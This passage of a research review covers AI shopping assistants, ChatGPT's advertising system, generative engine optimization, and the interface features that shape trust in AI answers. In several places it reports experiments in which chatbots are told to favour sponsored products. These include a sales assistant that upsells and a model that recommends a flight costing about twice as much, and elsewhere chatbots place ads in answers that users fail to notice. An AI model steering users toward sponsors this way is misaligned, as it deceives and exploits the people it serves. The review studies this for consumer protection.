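Werner and colleagues also describe sales tactics that are hard to reproduce in a ranked list. In an invented example, a shopper asks for a leather bag and the assistant suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one. It then asks whether the shopper carries a laptop, recommends a matching sleeve and, when the shopper hesitates, offers a discount on both. A search page can show related products but cannot ask a question and base its next offer on the answer. Neither experiment tested whether these tactics make people spend more, because each participant chose one item and did not pay for it.

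### Chat with nothing to sell

Even without a sponsor, a chat assistant could change what people buy by making good options easier or harder to find. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend from the same set of about 4,000 Ticketmaster listings. Some used menus and a search box, some used a chat assistant, and others used menus with a search box powered by the same AI as the chat assistant.

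To measure how much people valued their chosen event, the researchers offered them a series of choices between a ticket and an amount of cash, which ranged from $0 to $50 in $5 steps. One participant in 20 then received what they had picked for one of these choices, selected at random, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

| Measure | Menus and search box | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
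| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1–7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Search time (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Types of event searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

Allu and Kagan conclude that chat alone performed worst. In event value, only the difference between chat and the combined tool was statistically significant. The $2.96 gap between chat and the menus could easily be due to chance. But chat users took longer than menu users to find an event and were clearly less satisfied with it.

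The combined tool's results provide little evidence about the benefits of adding chat. About half of the people who had the tool used only the menus, and the tool was statistically indistinguishable from the menus and ordinary search box on every measure of value, time and satisfaction.

Chat users may have done worse because they could not see what was on offer. One person asked for food events, although the catalogue had only music, sport, and arts and theatre, which the menu would have made obvious. The difference was largest among the 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. Chat users in this group valued their choice $15.89 less than menu users did. The researchers found no reliable difference among everyone else. But they asked participants whether they had started with an event in mind only after the search, so the tool people used may have affected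 their answers.

Yet people may turn to chat for this kind of open-ended search. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that people used Wendao, an assistant built into the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, disproportionately for exploratory requests that are hard to put into keywords. People can prefer a tool for a task without getting better results from it, so this finding is consistent with the events experiment. Ctrip's users could also switch to ordinary search when the assistant did not help.

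A newer model did not improve the results in the events experiment, but the test was limited. The same software found and ranked the events whether the assistant used GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and the model only wrote the accompanying reply. A more capable model that planned its own searches or suggested other categories might have done better.

Chat users tended to choose from the first ten events, which could make a paid position at the top more valuable. They did so partly because the chat listed events by how closely they matched the request, while the menus listed them by date, so there was more reason to trust the top of the chat's list. In the book experiment, where people could judge this directly, placing sponsored titles first in a chat gained at most a small advantage over placing them first in search.

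### Real purchases

The participants in these experiments did not spend their own money. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides data on real purchases from a large international online retailer. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers contacted the retailer with a question before buying. The retailer randomly gave two-thirds of them an AI chatbot and sent the rest an automatic message saying that no customer service was available.

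The share of shoppers who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3% with the chatbot, an increase of 21.7%. Average spending per person, including those who bought nothing, rose by 16.3%, from about $1.68 to $1.95. Buyers did not spend detectably more each, so there was no sign of the upselling that Werner and colleagues warn about. Product returns did not increase over the following year, which suggests the chatbot was not generally talking people into purchases they regretted.

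This is strong evidence that a chatbot can increase sales compared with offering no help, but it doesn't compare chatbots with search, because both groups could use the shop's search page. The control group may also have bought less partly because the automatic message annoyed them. Fang and colleagues addressed this concern with further experiments, in which the chatbot performed about as well as human agents. They could not read the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot answered questions, pressured shoppers or did both. One of the five researchers worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it.

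The same retailer also used AI to raise sales through ordinary shop pages, without any conversation. Sales rose by 2.9% when a model interpreted and rewrote search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish before the shop's search engine processed them. AI-written descriptions on product pages raised sales by 2.1%. The chatbot's gains were larger, but this does not show that conversation sells better, because the chatbot helped people who had asked for help and would otherwise have received none, while the other two changes improved pages that already worked for millions of shoppers. Across the retailer's AI tools, newer and less active customers tended to respond most.

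In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked volunteers' conversations with five assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to the same people's later visits to 20 large online retailers. They focused on shoppers who had not visited the retailer in the previous week and had not mentioned it before the assistant did.

For every 100 answers that named a specific product at a shop, 2.07 led to a visit to that product's page within a day, up from 0.02 in comparable earlier weeks. On days when people looked at any product page at the shop, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while only 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to someone else. People were therefore not just visiting the shop's most popular products.

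People still compared products after getting the assistants' recommendations. Visits to products the answer had not named also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to at least 2.6. In the book experiment, by contrast, people could choose only from what the tool had shown them and were told not to look up the books elsewhere. A real shopper who browses further may find the alternatives that a sales assistant played down.

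The study was observational, so some people may have been about to look for the product anyway. Iannelli and Ai tested this in several ways. For example, shoppers had named only 8% of the matching products earlier in the conversation, and leaving those out barely changed the result. But the data cover visits, not purchases, and do not show how often people follow up a product they first saw in search results. As in their earlier work on browsing sessions, Iannelli and Ai do not disclose the size of the panel.

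After an assistant recommended a shop or product, 54% of visits to the shop followed a web search and only 11% came through the assistant's link. People often searched for the recommended product by name, so the shop would record an ordinary visit from a search engine. Sales reports that credit each purchase to the last link clicked could therefore credit search for a choice that the assistant had already shaped.

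## How does advertising reach chatbot users today?

Advertising in real chatbots mostly appears outside the answer, unlike in the book-shopping experiment, where the persuasive assistant put its sales talk into its recommendations. ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026 and shows them in a labelled box below its replies. Sellers can also try to get into the reply without buying an ad, by writing web pages that chatbots are more likely to find and use. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, or GEO.

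A labelled ad does not change the chatbot's answer. Promotion written into the answer adds an intent to persuade, while generative engine optimization (GEO) changes the source material the system uses to write its answer.

### Labelled ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, set out five principles. The central one, "answer independence", is a promise that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalised ads and always offer a way to avoid ads. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, the announcement followed reports in December that OpenAI's models could prioritise sponsored content in their responses.

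OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone looking for recipes, for example, might see an ad for grocery delivery. The more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can also switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

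OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly, reaching a pace of $1 billion a year in revenue by the end of August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In November, OpenAI signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad slots, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

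On 23 July, the marketing software company SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, and 25.94% of them came with an ad. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, which reports the results, notes that SE Ranking sells tools for tracking these ads. About one ad in seven was no closer in subject to its own prompt than to a random one.

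### How the system picks an ad

OpenAI explained the selection process in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises it. Suppose someone asks for recipes for a Mexican dinner party:

1. An advertising system, separate from the one that writes the answer, turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses both to find ads that might match, perhaps for hot sauce or meal kits.
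2. A language model trained for this job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks each candidate's relevance and the likelihood that people will engage with it. It also applies OpenAI's rules and the advertiser's targeting and budget.
4. An auction decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply.

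In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) calls the language model an "orchestrator" that infers what the user wants over several turns. The model can therefore use details that a single search query would rarely contain, such as the number of guests or the budget.

In February, OpenAI said that it would show the most relevant ad first, but its help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. In July, the company began testing placements shared by several advertisers and sold by second-price auction, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In the simplest version of this auction, an advertiser who bids $2.00 against a rival's $1.50 wins and pays about $1.50.

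ChatGPT can't see the ads unless the user shares one with it, but the advertising system reads the current conversation. If the user allows personalised ads, it can also draw on past chats and on what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

An ad could still benefit from appearing just below a helpful answer on the same subject. The first sales figures give little sign of a large advantage. A visit from a ChatGPT ad earned shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. One advertiser was paying $1.72 per click. If that price were typical, shops would make back only about half of what they spent:

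$0.89 ÷ $1.72 ≈ 0.52

OpenAI, by contrast, cites an online shop that made three times what it spent, but a company promoting its ads would naturally choose a success. Neither figure measures persuasion directly, because people who click on a Google ad may already be closer to buying, and some customers would have bought without seeing an ad in either place.

### Looser rules on health, money and law

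In January, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It has since narrowed that exclusion and allowed more kinds of advertisers. The table combines the changes reported by Search Engine Journal with those in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November.

| 2026 | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stops excluding conversations about medical, legal and financial advice by default |
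| July | OpenAI specifies which health and finance categories can qualify, and in which countries |
| August | OpenAI adds rules on housing and job listings but still bans ads for legal services |
| By 20 November | Licensed American lawyers can advertise |

OpenAI's current rules keep ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and out of those involving grief, serious financial hardship or urgent legal trouble. General discussion or a passing mention of such a subject does not necessarily rule out an ad. In the United States, OpenAI can approve individual advertisers of products such as health insurance, dietary supplements, credit cards and personal loans. It bans all political ads.

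Under OpenAI's rules, someone comparing health insurance plans could see an ad, while someone describing a parent's cancer should not. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its commercial healthcare prompts, but this does not show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping queries and not personal conversations. Cases in between are harder. If someone asks about loans without mentioning that they are behind on the rent, the software has to infer the hardship.

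Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that OpenAI's February announcement still contained the original, broader exclusion. A user who read only that page would expect more protection than the current rules provide.

### Who sees the ads

ChatGPT's ads don't reach everyone equally. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Over more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The researchers published the results in August, and Communicate Online describes them in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) returned to the subject in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an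 American think tank.

Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. For every extra $1,000 in median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were multiplied by 0.98. That sounds tiny, but it compounds. Between neighbourhoods with median incomes of $50,000 and $100,000, the odds would be multiplied by:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The account from the richer neighbourhood would have about a third of the odds. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47, before allowing for the margin of error.

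The study cannot explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated people may have had different kinds of conversation. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but caution that the sample was too small to settle the question. Real differences in exposure are probably larger than those the audit measured, because people who can afford the more expensive plans see no ads.

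The audit also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, as OpenAI had promised. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of them, and most ads promoted a company instead of a particular product. The audit found about three ads for every 100 conversations, far fewer than SE Ranking found. SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

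### Other companies' positions

Google puts ads in its AI search products. It introduced them to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Ads also appear in AI Mode, where a separate SE Ranking test found them on only 2.64% of commercial healthcare searches, compared with 28.69% for ChatGPT. The two rates are not directly comparable, because SE Ranking chose the AI Mode search terms for triggering ordinary Google ads. But Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

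*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Microsoft has ad formats designed for its Copilot assistant and that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising. A conversation with Meta's AI can therefore influence the ads someone sees even if the chatbot never shows one.

Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists the company's commitments as of May: no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses, and no unrequested product placements. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the promise. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, it ran a Super Bowl advertisement on the subject and is betting that ads will drive people away from ChatGPT.

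### Promotion inside the answer

A company that wanted to sell space in the answer itself would first choose a sponsor, perhaps by auction. It would then tell the model to favour the sponsor's product, as the researchers did in the book-shopping experiment, or add the product to a finished answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reviews more elaborate designs. In one, each advertiser has its own language model, and the advertisers' bids determine how much each model influences each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Another runs an auction for each segment of the answer and retrieves ads according to relevance and price.

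These designs come from research. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no public documentation of a working product that auctions space inside its generated text. A company could still favour sponsors by private agreement, and users would struggle to detect it.

It is fairly easy, technically, to make a chatbot advertise. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment in which a gentle instruction led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also warns that small choices in test setup can change the results substantially, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real service.

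Users can't be relied on to notice ads in a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that included personalised ads in its answers with 179 people. Participants often failed to recognise the ads and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive, and considered the answers less trustworthy.

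That combination of results matters more than the failure to notice the advertising. As with the persuasive book assistant, a company could not use satisfaction ratings to find out whether its users would accept hidden advertising, because people can rate answers highly until they learn that the answers contain ads.

Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted the AI less when a product they had asked about carried an advertising disclosure, because the AI seemed less neutral. OpenAI, however, said in March that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. Both findings may be right, since ChatGPT's ads sit below the answer and people may not see them as part of its advice. But OpenAI did not explain how it measured trust, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

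Many people say they accept ads in exchange for free access, including most members of Forrester's consumer panel. However, the panel members disliked ads that made it hard to tell help from promotion, and did not want companies to use or sell their data without permission. In a survey cited by Ji and colleagues, some users of AI assistants said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. People who withheld their preferences and budget for this reason would get less useful advice, even if no advertiser influenced the answers.

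### Web pages written for chatbots

Sellers can use generative engine optimization (GEO) without an agreement with the company that runs the chatbot. When someone asks for a tent that won't leak, an assistant that searches the web tends to pick passages close in meaning to the request. It might overlook a manufacturer's page that gives only a technical waterproof rating. If the page also says that the tent stays dry through a night of heavy rain, it matches the request more closely, and the assistant is more likely to retrieve it. The claim may then appear in the answer as part of the assistant's own advice.

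Sellers can also try to get mentioned on other people's pages. Search Engine Journal offers its paying members a session on how to get into Reddit threads that AI systems cite. It also promotes a webinar on rewriting product descriptions in shoppers' words and making product pages "readable to AI".

Trying to get mentioned in AI answers is already part of ordinary marketing. Brands pay for tools that rate how often AI answers mention them, but they struggle to prove that the resulting changes bring in money, according to Digiday, a marketing publication. One reason is that shops often can't trace a visit back to a chatbot. Iannelli and Ai did observe visits after assistants named a product, so sellers still have good reason to try.

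Companies have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results, but a shopper reading a list of links can see that a claim comes from the manufacturer's website. A chatbot's answer can repeat the claim without that clue, and it carries no "Sponsored" label because nobody paid the chatbot's operator. OpenAI's promise of answer independence concerns advertising on its own platform, so it does not protect users against companies that influence answers through their own web pages.

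GEO can also improve answers. A clear description helps an assistant find a suitable tent, and a small manufacturer may reach people who would otherwise never have heard of it. It becomes a problem when sellers exaggerate or plant recommendations, because a single weak source can be enough to put a false claim into an AI answer, as with the boxing result that Grossman and colleagues describe.

### Will the need for revenue reach the answers?

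The main argument for advertising is that it pays for a service for people who cannot or will not subscribe. Ji and colleagues modelled a company with no competitors that chooses its prices, the quality of its answers and the number of ads. In their model, ads can fund a useful service for people who would get nothing if the company relied on subscriptions alone. But paying customers can end up worse off, because ads make the cheaper plans less attractive and so let the company charge more for the same ad-free service. A moderate limit on advertising can be best for users overall, because it keeps some of the funding and protects quality. Competition between chatbots, which the model leaves out, would make these price increases harder.

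Supporters can also point out that OpenAI has built separate systems for ads and answers, and would risk losing the trust of more than a billion weekly users if it broke its promise.

Critics doubt that the separation will last. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, calls advertisers a second customer, "the one with the real money". According to The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way*, the best ad is one that nobody recognises as an ad, so OpenAI will move towards more sophisticated formats.

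Internal documents showed that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year equals about 7% of that loss. If clicks cost advertisers much more than they bring in, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make the ads more effective.

OpenAI has so far loosened its rules on who can advertise and where ads can appear, but it still promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers. The critics were right to expect advertising to expand, but there is no public evidence that advertisers have influenced the answers.

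Advertising could also become more persuasive without breaking the promise to keep ChatGPT's answers independent. In January, OpenAI suggested that people might soon be able to ask questions through an ad before buying, and its help page now describes messaging an advertiser this way. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. If a seller's own chatbot answered those messages, it could use the same sales tactics as the persuasive book assistant, though people would at least know they were talking to a seller.

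Users cannot check for themselves whether ChatGPT favours advertisers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* notes that they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning that shapes its responses. The audit by Lurie and colleagues counted visible ads, so it would not have revealed a subtle preference in the text. Outside researchers could look for one by asking ChatGPT the same product questions before and after companies start advertising, and comparing how often it recommends those companies and similar ones that don't advertise.

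## Which design features make people trust an AI answer?

Readers usually can't see how an AI system chose its sources or words, so they have to judge its answer by what is on the screen, such as links, coloured highlights and a friendly or neutral tone. People say in surveys that they trust AI answers less than search results, but in experiments they often act on AI answers without checking them, even when the answers are wrong.

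These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. Stated trust is what people say about a tool or an answer, while reliance is how they use the answer, in particular whether they accept it without checking. Attitude change is a third outcome, and a design feature can affect one of the three without affecting the others.

### Low trust and heavy use

YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) and also polled people in 18 other markets. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports that among Americans who search online, 28% trust information from an AI assistant and 70% trust information from a search engine.

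The 28% includes many people who don't use AI to search. This matters because users and non-users give very different answers. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people across its international survey trust news from chatbots, but the figure is 44% among users and 17% among non-users. About 10% use chatbots for news each week, so the overall figure mostly reflects the views of people who don't:

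0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

Using a chatbot may increase trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them.

People also use tools they only partly trust. Among Americans who search with AI, 16% told YouGov that they start there, while 32% said they turn to it after trying other sources. Many people also see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, while about half use chatbots.

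Trust is higher when surveys ask about AI answers in search results. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 50% of people who had recently seen such answers said they trusted them. Many gave speed and convenience as a reason, so stated trust may partly measure satisfaction rather than belief that the answer is accurate.

People's reports of how often they check sources are even harder to interpret. In the same survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources. This doesn't fit the tracking data from Chapekis and colleagues, in which Americans clicked a source in an AI summary in about 1% of visits, although the Reuters Institute describes its figures as broadly in line with web-tracking data. If a third of people clicked a source in even half of the summaries they saw, the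 rate would be at least 16%. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

In the 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19% from search. The chatbot figure is so low because most of the other respondents never use chatbots for news. Among people who do, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette.

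### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

To separate distrust of AI from distrust of its answers, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, presented the same information to some participants as AI search results and to others as traditional results. The study involved 4,927 Americans and nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime, with answers taken from Google's AI Overviews. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

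On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when it carried the AI label. The trust result is less secure than the sharing result. Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled the records of who had been in which group to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the real ones, and the trust gap between AI and traditional search was the only result whose level of statistical significance changed. When they analyzed each question separately, the AI label significantly reduced trust only for the one on inflation. The label therefore seems to reduce trust somewhat, but the evidence does not suggest an effect close to the 42-point gap in YouGov's survey.

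Reference links had a more reliable effect. When Li and Aral added them to some of the AI answers, people trusted those answers more and were more willing to share them. Broken, invalid or invented links raised trust about as much as accurate ones. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. When the nine questions were analyzed separately, the increase was statistically significant for three of them, on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. The links may still have had smaller effects on the other six, which would be harder to detect with only one question's data.

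*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. In the live question-answering experiment, answers had no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were relevant while others were random.

The likely reason is that a bad citation looks like a good one until somebody opens it. If few people do, a false link can raise trust nearly as much as a real one. When YouGov asked AI searchers what would most increase their trust in an answer, the most common choice was clear links to sources, at 16%. Such links let careful readers check the answer, but they also reassure everyone else, whether or not the sources support it.

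Li and Aral tested two other features. One was a line showing what percentage of users had found the answer helpful. People trusted answers with negative ratings less than those with positive ones, even though the researchers had picked the percentages at random, from 65% to 95% for positive ratings and from 5% to 35% for negative ones. The other feature was Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including a statement that drawing on high-quality web results reduces errors. It had no effect on trust on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

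### What people do with a wrong answer

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people would act on an answer, which ratings can't show, using a task that had correct answers. The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some people used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose but could not hold a conversation.

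The first four pairs were easy for the AI. The researchers chose the fifth because the model tended to get the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space wrong, confusing the figures for seats up and seats folded down.

| Measure | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision (minutes) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, easy pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, difficult pair | 93% | 47% |
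| Rating of the overall experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI users' choices on the difficult pair depended entirely on the tool's answers. Of the 51 people who used it, 27 received a wrong answer and all chose the wrong car. The other 24 received accurate information and chose correctly. Much of the difference in accuracy came from how people worded their queries. Among those who made a single query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while those who got an accurate one had tended to rewrite it. Everyone who asked four or more questions got accurate answers.

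Afterwards, people rated the two tools about equally reliable, even though many of the AI users had just acted on false information. Nothing on the screen had indicated the error. This is the clearest case of people's stated trust not matching their reliance. Their choices differed by 46 percentage points between the tools, a difference that would not have been visible in a survey based on these ratings.

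The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2023, with a model that could not search the web. People using current chatbots would encounter fewer mistakes of this kind, but they would not necessarily be better at spotting them, since people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a way to make errors easier to spot. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. In the second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3, they used these probabilities to colour the measurements in the answers. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green. A second group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw plain text.

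On the pair of cars designed to mislead, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both highlight colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The highlights worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question compared both cars, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the previous pair, where the tool was right, 5 of 24 people with highlights asked one, so they were responding to the warning rather than checking everything.

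This result shows the effect of highlighting when it works almost perfectly. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the final pair. The errors therefore coincided with low confidence, and anyone who asked again would get the right figures. Even in these favourable conditions, more than four in ten people with highlights chose the wrong car. Outside the laboratory, a model can be confident and wrong, and a green highlight would then make the error more convincing.

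Li and Aral also tested highlighting text in orange where the model had low confidence and in green where it had high confidence. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share, even when some of the text was green, though the reduction was greater when people saw only orange. Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically significant change in how reliable people considered the tool.

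The two results are compatible. With about 40 people in each group, the SUV experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in trust. Its average ratings did fall slightly, from 4.1 with plain text to 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone. Li and Aral also asked about the answer people had just seen, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues asked at the end about the tool.

Highlighting that lowers trust is useful if people lose trust in the parts of an answer that are wrong. A company that judged highlighting only by its effect on trust would probably reject it even if it had this benefit. Li and Aral couldn't tell whether it did, because their participants made no decisions that could turn out to be right or wrong. Likewise, the hedged wording that Wu and colleagues tested made answers less influential, which is a benefit only if the answers deserve doubt.

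### Who checks, and why

Most people who use a chatbot can also use a search engine to check any answer that seems doubtful. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether this keeps them from accepting wrong answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers made half of the suggestions wrong. Participants could click a "Web Search" button below the chatbot or visit any other website, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

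Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on habit. For each of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 people did so for none of the questions and 54 did so for some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened ordinary web pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject many correct answers.

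People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open other sources. Trust helped them when the chatbot was right, because they accepted its answer, and hurt them when it was wrong. Since the researchers measured trust at the end, some people may have reported low trust because their checks had just uncovered errors. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, but it is similarly unclear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious.

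Two other sources seem to contradict this. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with greater trust in the AI results clicked on them more but spent less time on them.

This may be because people click for different reasons. Someone who likes an answer may open a link to read more, and someone who doubts it may open the same link to check it. The Reuters Institute found that 51% of chatbot users who click through to news do so for more detail. The Decoder, citing the same research, reports that 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. A company therefore can't treat clicks on its citations as evidence that users are checking its answers.

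When the chatbot was wrong, people who checked its answer by opening more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and they took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A quick search would probably help more on easier questions. The study also encouraged checking by putting a search button on every page and paying people a small amount for each question, so a larger share of people probably never check in ordinary use.

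### A warmer tone

*The Decision to Verify* also randomly assigned people to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm version rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, changing the tone but not the facts. It opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would agree with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone who would otherwise have a 40% chance of agreeing would have about a 58% chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a quadrupling of the odds.

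A friendly tone may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The results fit this simpler explanation as well as they fit the paper's claim that warmth increases reliance on wrong answers in particular. Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with correct answers by a factor of 1.9, nearly as much as for wrong answers, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was also not statistically significant when the researchers combined all the questions, and people who had the warm chatbot were not detectably less accurate when it was wrong.

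Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer elsewhere. If warmth increases reliance, it probably does so when people settle on an answer, not by discouraging them from checking. Users also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A colder chatbot might have produced a larger difference.

### From trust to opinions

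Greater trust in an answer does not necessarily lead to a larger change of opinion. For example, the openly persuasive chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues changed people's views even though they considered it biased. Researchers studying interface design have mostly measured trust or reliance, not changes in opinion.

| Feature | Stated trust | Reliance | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Higher, even with false links | Not tested with wrong answers | Unclear |
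| Confidence highlighting | Lower in the larger experiment | Lower when the answer is wrong | Not tested |
| Other users' ratings | Higher with good ratings than bad | Not tested | Not tested |
| Explanation of how the AI works | No average effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warm tone | Not tested separately | Possibly higher | No detectable boost to flattery |

Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone did not detectably change how much sycophantic replies shifted people's judgement of their own conflicts.

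The entry for links rests mainly on He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*. They had 394 Americans research one of three policy questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Everyone used the same AI system, which searched the web, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five layouts:

- no visible sources
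- a list that stayed hidden until the user opened it
- cards that appeared when the user pointed at a citation
- a full list below each answer
- a sidebar that placed each source next to the sentence citing it

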